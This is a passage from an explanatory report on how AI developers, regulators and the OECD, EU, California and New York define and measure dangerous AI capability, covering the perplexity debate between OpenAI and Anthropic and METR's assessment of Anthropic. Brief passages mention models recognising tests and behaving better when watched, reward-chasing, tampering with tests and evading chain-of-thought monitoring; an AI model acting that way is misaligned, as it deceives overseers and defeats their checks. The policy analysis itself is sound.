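Anterola and colleagues estimate that publicly releasing a model at the level of Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion in additional harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's SB 53. They estimate that the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring the harm below that figure.

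The $68 billion estimate is weak, as they largely acknowledge. They chose the success rates, numbers of attempts and release factors themselves, and scaled the calculation to an estimated $500 billion in annual worldwide losses from cybercrime, though those losses could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out the help AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled three quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion. California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while their figure adds up many small ones over a year. They are confident only that public release would exceed their limit, and even that depends on their assumptions about attacks.

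Their proposed threshold doesn't depend on this calculation. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model can complete the whole 32-step attack, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model had managed it before 2026. To prevent a single lucky success from meeting the threshold, they require the lower end of a confidence interval, a range of plausible success rates, to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they chose, any success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky attempt would still be enough unless the companies agreed on a stricter rule.

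### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not set a threshold. With cyber attacks, researchers can count incidents, study breaches and watch models attack a practice network, then correct their estimates. But sophisticated modern biological attacks have almost never been attempted, and nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds or how many casualties it causes. Experts can estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the casualties, but researchers have no record of attacks to check those estimates against.

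A good test of a model's dangerous capability would cover the whole process, leave room for models to improve and be accepted by several companies. Anterola and colleagues found none that met all three conditions. Models already score about as high as they can on some written tests. The most realistic trials came from a single company, and outsiders could not repeat them. A high score for knowledge is also weak evidence that someone could overcome the practical obstacles, though those obstacles may be shrinking as laboratories automate more of their work.

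The companies thus agree on how to word the definition of dangerous capability in biology but lack a way to measure it. Better drafting would do little to fix this, because they need evidence. For cyber attacks, they have a usable measurement but disagree on the wording, which better drafting could help resolve.

Anterola and colleagues found a common minimum for models that speed up AI research itself, namely progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. To reconcile the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, they had to read Anthropic's "several months" as three. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating" progress, was vague enough to fit, but this is weak agreement because the company had never committed to a number. The companies would also need a way to measure progress, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether to use perplexity, a score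 for how well a model predicts text.

### How conflicting interests make words vague

A classic economic model offers one reason why companies and regulators might end up using words like "significant" and "high". In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel consider an informed person and a decision-maker who want similar but not identical decisions. The informed person can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it.

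In the standard case, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one it would prefer, and the preferred decisions always differ by the same amount, b. Crawford and Sobel showed that the informed person's messages can then distinguish N grades only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

If b is 0.05, three grades give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2, so the two can communicate with at most three grades. If b is 0.25, even two grades give exactly 1, which is too high. That leaves only one grade, so the message is the same whatever the truth is, and the decision-maker learns nothing from it.

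Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on this scale. The regulator wants the strictness of its response to equal the danger, and the developer wants it to be 0.05 lower. Reporting exact numbers wouldn't work, because a developer with a model at 0.60 would report 0.55 to get the response it wants. The regulator would learn to add 0.05 to every report, and the developer would then report an even lower number.

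Three grades work if the boundaries are in the right places. "Low" must run from 0 to about 0.53, "medium" from there to about 0.87, and "high" from there to 1. The regulator responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. A developer with a model at 0.60 would like a response of 0.55. Saying "medium" gets a response 0.15 stricter than it wants, and saying "low" gets one 0.28 more lenient than it wants, so it truthfully says "medium". However, "low" covers more than half the scale, so a regulator who hears it learns very little.

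The model only illustrates how a conflict of interest could keep language imprecise. Nobody has measured b for an AI company and its regulator. Companies also talk to competitors and the public, and they publish test results that outsiders can sometimes check. Someone who lies in a safety report may face a penalty, whereas the model assumes no penalty for lying.

The vague wording could also come from ignorance, which would fit Microsoft's case for qualitative levels and the lack of evidence on biology. If the companies still refuse to put a number on "significant" once they have a good test for it, conflicting interests become the more likely explanation. A regulator who suspects such a conflict should put more effort into outside testing than into the wording, because testing lets others check the companies' claims.

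### A standards body run by the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the largest developers, now want to write common standards. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but then planned their own authority.

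The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan, who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No major outlet appears to have confirmed a launch since.

Their model is FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. An AI authority without government oversight would copy FINRA's self-regulation but not the supervision it operates under.

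A shared body could still do what separate policies can't, such as choose one baseline, set the computing budget for a test and decide whether a science graduate counts as a novice. It could also record how it settled borderline cases, which would help companies and evaluators apply the terms in the same way. Whether it does any of this depends on how far its members will accept decisions that go against their own interests.

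### The White House accord

In May 2026 a US government testing centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not use any definitions in it or point out cases they got wrong.

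At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

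The accord is mostly an agreement about procedure. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and auditors are to assess whether the controls work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, two auditors could each approve a company's controls even if the two companies define a dangerous model differently.

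The latest deadlines come from a meeting on 3 December 2026, which CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Because the standards are internal, the companies could meet both deadlines without agreeing on a single threshold.

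In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks instead that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

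### Market power and antitrust

Companies that write the definitions can also decide who bears the costs. Smaller developers objected to the government's unpublished framework in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. They have more reason to worry about a body run by three of the largest companies. A $5 million evaluation is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up.

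The usual reply is that duties should depend on capability, so a small company with a weak model would have none. This helps only if the small company can afford to show that its model is below the threshold. A short screening test could be enough in most cases, provided that the large companies don't choose one that their rivals are bound to fail.

Even the choice of baseline affects competition. If the baseline is fixed at 2021, a newcomer has to meet the full cost of safeguards for abilities that the leading companies already sell. If the baseline moves, those abilities become part of it, and the newcomer can match the leaders' existing products without crossing the threshold. The newcomer therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a moving baseline, which allows risk to rise gradually.

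The treatment of downloadable models is harder to judge. Anterola and colleagues propose a method that can assign these models a higher expected harm than the same models run on a company's own servers. There is a good reason for this, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they download, but the rule would also benefit companies that earn most of their money by selling access. A definition can benefit the people who wrote it and still be right, so a critic has to examine the evidence on misuse as well as the motive.

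Antitrust law is a separate problem, because competitors who agree to delay products may be restricting supply. It can also apply to technical standard-setting. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and the proposal failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this campaign was not immune from antitrust liability.

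Supporters of common thresholds can reply that companies will copy the weakest rule if there is no shared minimum. The version that Anterola and colleagues propose would also leave every company free to be stricter. An AI standards body could lower the legal risk by publishing its tests, admitting smaller companies and outside experts, and accepting government supervision. Competition lawyers would find the agreement easier to defend if it covered only definitions and measurements, and each company decided alone whether to release a model. But people living near the waterworks would then have no assurance that a company would hold back a model that failed the test.

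## The 2026 exchange over how to measure general capability

Company policies mostly set thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of a model's general capability, so that developers could agree on points at which to stop and wait for better safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later. Both published figures that AI companies usually keep secret, so outsiders can follow their argument over an operational definition in detail.

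### How perplexity works

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers take text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 for three tokens in a row. The loss is the average of their natural logarithms with the sign reversed:

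loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which here gives about 2.15. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Loss and log-perplexity are two names for the same number, and lower is better.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers adjust it to lower this loss on an enormous amount of text. Later they teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Pretraining loss describes the model before those later stages.

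### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki made his case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* dates to 22 November. He argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later training draws them out. He matched OpenAI's scores with the abilities that appeared at each level:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New abilities |
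|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

These small drops add up over a text. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the actual text about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

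Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until their monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thinks AI could produce a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date.

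His figures are weaker evidence than they look. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that loss and mathematics may have improved together only because everything about AI was improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the newsletter quotes, adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki accepts Yudkowsky's point and says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so a limit in that range would protect against a danger that nobody can yet describe.

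He also lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It does not capture advances made outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning. And because some text is impossible to predict, nobody knows how low the score can go.

### Comparing scores between companies

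Two equally good models can get different scores because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same 1,000 bytes of text the same probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. One company divides the text into 250 tokens and reports a loss of 0.8 per token. The other divides it into 200 tokens and reports a loss of 1.0 per token. If both companies divided by the number of bytes instead, they would both report 0.2.

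Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte as such a measure. According to thezvi, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text with OpenAI's permission, dividing the text into tokens the same way. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. So two companies can compare scores when one lets the other use its test, though Suleyman called this access a special case.

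Using bits per byte would still leave open which text to test models on. OpenAI reports scores on a fixed sample of its own code, and a model trained on similar code has an advantage that may have little to do with general ability. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. OpenAI's own curve may not be fully consistent, since the company changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

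The figures Anthropic later published had the same limitation. Kaplan pointed out that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders therefore can't tell which company a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale would stop first, or whether either company's stance on limits happens to suit its competitive position.

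### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees with much of this but objects to using loss as the basis for a limit. He wants to prevent AI systems from building better successors without human oversight, welcomes OpenAI's figures and offers to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also describes the proposal accurately, including the part about other measurements, although some news reports reduced it to a single speed limit.

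He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. His figures for OpenAI's models were more striking:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
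|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Public scores from Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, also put o3 (about 147) above o1 (about 143). Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reinforcement learning for reasoning.

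Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the spare computing power into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models less safe, because a model trained on badly designed rewards may learn to chase scores instead of doing what people want.

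More pretraining may help with safety. In Anthropic's automated tests, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models are getting better at recognising tests, so the larger model may simply behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

### Potential and performance

The counterexamples show that loss does not measure what a finished model can do. Pachocki had not quite claimed that it does, since he was writing about latent abilities. He could reply that GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3 and scored lower only because it lacked the same training in reasoning. If the two men followed Chalmers's method and replaced "capability" with two terms, "potential after pretraining" and "performance after all training", they might agree about every model in the table.

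They would still have to decide what to limit, and on that question the history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan. As thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came nearly three years apart. A limit on loss set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pachocki's best reply is that this has changed. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, and the models that produced the new mathematics came after that fall.

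Kaplan would rather combine several checks: capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Lorica, commenting two days later, likewise wants more attention to monitoring and to how much AI contributes to building new models.

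These alternatives have some of the same faults as loss. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. Anthropic's version of the index adds many private tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A limit of 150 on Anthropic's index would be no easier for an outsider to check than a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's code.

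### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One of Kaplan's suggestions, measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, had already been the subject of a long joint exercise. In May, METR (2026), the evaluator that also featured in the forecasters' best crux, concluded that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's survey of how people used the model had a small sample and coarse questions.

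From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with much better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes access to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. The team also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains.

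METR controlled the conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

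Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9 times that rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

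The baseline was a problem here too, because if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, "twice as fast" makes the recent change look bigger than it is. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

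Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The argument about helping other developers is serious, but a second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing anything.

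Views still differed within each organisation as well as between them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, while Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share. METR's team was not unanimous about the overall rate, and METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress as it received more detailed information. Better access evidently affected how the team interpreted the evidence, but it did not bring everyone to the same interpretation.

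### A disagreement about a factor of two

METR and Anthropic disagreed less about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research than about how to describe the speedup. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it suspected was too high, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Brinsa recounts that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

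Both phrases are true of 1.97, but a reader of the public version could easily imagine a figure of 1.4. METR concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two sides had nearly the same measurement but chose wording that gave different impressions, whereas in biology companies had accepted similar wording without a shared measurement.

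They also disagreed about whether a threshold applied. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After reading the October assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People who agree that the danger is low can still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, and an early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still low.

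### Concessions without a procedure

Pachocki and Kaplan wrote on behalf of competitors, but both conceded a good deal. Pachocki named the main fault in his measure before Kaplan gave examples of it. Kaplan granted that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. That is a good reason to worry about pretraining, since chain-of-thought monitors can read only what a model writes. Kaplan still thinks developers can catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with tests, if they strengthen separate monitoring models as the main models grow.

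These concessions narrowed the argument to whether a limit on loss, alongside other measurements, would slow dangerous progress or merely redirect it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest criteria for defining a related term. They want a definition that slows progress when developers restrict the activities it covers, still works when companies try to get round it, and lets reasonable experts agree on how to apply it. Experts could agree on how to apply a loss limit if companies shared a test text and a unit, but Kaplan's examples suggest that the limit would work badly when companies tried to get round it.

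Anthropic's own pause has a similar weakness. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research would continue and could make up some of the lost time. Lorica reports that Anthropic objected to a limit on pretraining on much the same grounds, because developers could use the wait to find better training methods.

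The two companies had no agreed procedure for taking the discussion further. Each chose its own test text and published when it wanted to, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a discussion of perplexity could help companies meet their commitments under the White House accord, but the accord's deadlines cover internal standards and auditors, not a shared measure. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether Kaplan's examples justified dropping the proposal or adding a second measurement to it.

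An outside evaluator could do part of that job by keeping a secret test text and scoring every company's base models on it in bits per byte. It could also test Pachocki's claim about potential by giving two base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and comparing the results. If the model with the lower loss then performed much better, the case for limiting loss as well as performance would be stronger. The companies would need to agree beforehand on how large the difference must be and on a date by which they would act on the result.

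## How governments and international bodies wrote definitions of AI harm

OpenAI and Anthropic had no one to settle their argument over how to measure capability. Legislatures and international organisations have ways of reaching a decision, and several have written definitions of AI harm since 2022. Some got agreement by attaching no duties to the definition, while others attached fines and settled the wording by a vote.

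### How the OECD defined an AI incident

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, wanted governments to learn from AI failures in other countries, which would require governments to report the same kinds of events. In July and August 2022, OECD staff presented a trial definition at two informal workshops. Participants came from the European Commission, the American standards agency NIST, a European standards body, a public database of AI incidents and several research groups.

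Participants soon struggled to define "harm". *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) reports that they thought "broad consensus on a succinct meaning of 'harm' may be impractical". They suggested instead agreeing on a process in which the people affected and the people responsible would assess each case together. Some wanted the definition to include violations of rights, such as privacy, as well as injuries and financial losses. Others warned that it can be hard to show that a violation caused anyone tangible harm.

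Drafts from this period differed on how human rights relate to harm. One defined an AI incident as an event that caused harm *or* infringed human rights. Another defined it as an event that caused harm, *including* by infringing human rights. The two definitions cover much the same events, but only the second treats a rights violation as a harm in itself. The second draft also had "allegedly" in square brackets. If that word had stayed, an unproven complaint could have counted as an incident.

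The OECD's staff then compared more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks from fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and found that the same terms had different meanings. In EU aviation law, a "serious incident" is an event in which an accident was highly probable, even if nobody was hurt. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the same phrase for events that lead to death or other serious harm, so yearly totals of serious incidents in aviation and AI would not be comparable.

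A formal expert group took over in January 2023, with co-chairs from the European Commission, NIST, the White House and a Slovenian research institute. The group discussed the definitions at six meetings, and government delegates discussed them at five. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's account, reports that the deliberations lasted over 18 months. A committee of member governments approved the definitions in March 2024, and the OECD published them in May.

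Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
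- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of them.

### Separating actual from potential harm

Having separate terms for "incident" and "hazard" helped the experts avoid a difficult argument. Participants in the 2022 workshops wanted to learn from cases where an AI system nearly caused harm, but they also wanted to limit the legal burden on businesses. With only the term "incident", they would have had to either leave out near misses or treat them like injuries. With both terms, a government can require reports of incidents and just keep count of hazards. Giving the two senses of "uplift" separate names is the same approach. The OECD's papers don't record who compromised on what, so it is hard to be sure how much the distinction helped.

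The experts first tried three categories. A self-driving car on sale with a known defect was a hazard, a car that ran through a junction without hitting anything was a near miss, and a car that hit someone was an incident. By 2024 they had moved near misses into the hazard category, so they only had to distinguish hazards from incidents.

The two terms would do little to settle the waterworks dispute. "Plausibly" has no probability attached, and "directly or indirectly leads to" includes no baseline to compare the outcome with, so the developer and the evaluator would still have to choose one.

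A serious AI incident is one that causes a death, serious harm to health or property, or something comparable, but Perset and Aranda note that each jurisdiction may define "serious" differently. The experts agreed that election interference is a harm but not on how to classify it. Countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure can classify it as harm to that infrastructure, and others can classify it as harm to communities.

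The sceptics at the 2022 workshops were largely right, because the OECD produced a list of harms instead of a succinct definition, and two of the list's four entries use the word "harm". The list may be enough for sorting news reports into a database, since hardly anyone disputes that a broken leg counts as harm.

### Who uses the OECD's terms

The OECD has used these definitions most. Its online monitor collects incidents and hazards from the press, and its expert group's page, *AI Incidents*, describes the monitor as a "reality check" on the definitions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats both definitions word for word or nearly so, and builds a reporting form around them. The form has 29 questions, chosen from 88 candidates, and seven are mandatory. It is meant to complement national rules, and each country decides how to respond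 to what it learns.

Some of the apparent international agreement on definitions comes from one body copying another. The OECD's experts wrote their definition of a serious incident to match the one in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament adopted the Act's text on 13 March 2024, a day before the OECD's committee approved its paper. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) on reporting serious incidents is in turn meant to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible", but the legal definition is still the one in the Act.

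Two of the expert group's co-chairs still sounded dissatisfied in February 2026. Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026) reports that Elham Tabassi, formerly of NIST, told a summit in New Delhi that "we need standardised definitions of incidents and accidents". Marko Grobelnik complained that current monitoring doesn't show why an incident happened. This is a serious gap because the definition depends on whether an AI system led to the harm.

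### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can't test a model for an effect on society as a whole, so the definition had to be broken down into a list of specific risks.

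The Commission gave the job to independent experts, who were to write a voluntary Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people took part, from AI companies, universities, civil society groups and copyright holders. They worked in four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The groups' chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the drafts. Participants commented on them in meetings and in writing, but did not vote. The first draft came out in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July, after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

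The list of systemic risks got shorter along the way. The first draft named six:

- cyber attacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, only cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation remained on the compulsory list. Discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could choose to consider.

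The chairs' shorter list caused the sharpest dispute over the definition. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that the chairs were making protections for fundamental rights and democracy optional. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process because it thought the draft neglected the public's access to reliable information. The critics had a good argument from the text, since the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights by name. The chairs' list had some support in the text too, because the Act covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can also discriminate against job applicants.

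The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks and also requires companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the four as the starting point for choosing its test cases, so the list has begun to shape how outsiders think about the subject. But the Code doesn't define how much of each risk is acceptable, so each company writes its own criteria and has to justify them to the Commission.

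Some companies also objected. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the other large American developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Campaigners had complained that developers got separate workshops with the chairs, so the companies that signed may have had more say over the text than might be expected given how many people took part.

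### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies had already made a looser promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They came from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish the details before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

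The text left each company to decide what was intolerable. It allowed for advice from governments but did not require any company to take it. This let Meta, Zhipu AI and Anthropic sign the same document, and it led to the varied company thresholds that outsiders have been comparing since. Most of the 166 experts surveyed later that year thought companies should not set such thresholds alone.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on proposals for thresholds of severe risk before the Paris meeting, but that meeting produced no shared threshold. A critic can still use the Seoul text to hold a company to whatever that company wrote, but not to argue that what it wrote was too lenient.

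### Putting numbers on catastrophe

California and New York went further and put figures into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The figures get most of the attention, but the incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

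- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an amateur follows the new model's instructions, shuts down a city's water and causes 60 deaths. The number of deaths is over the limit, but the second item covers only cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight, and a person directed this one. Unless the model had also escaped someone's control, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, and comparing only the numbers in such laws would miss this.

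SB 53 also sets a baseline, at least for information, that agrees with the evaluator's position. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a search engine as the alternative, but not a free older model.

The figures seem to have come from bargaining over successive bills. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered harms that caused at least $500 million in damage or "mass casualties", a term it didn't quantify. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely,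 and the amended version uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither state seems to have published a calculation supporting the figure of 50.

The figure of 50 can still work as a stipulation because it is clear and a court can apply it. The figure also made agreement between the two states simple, since New York only had to copy it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

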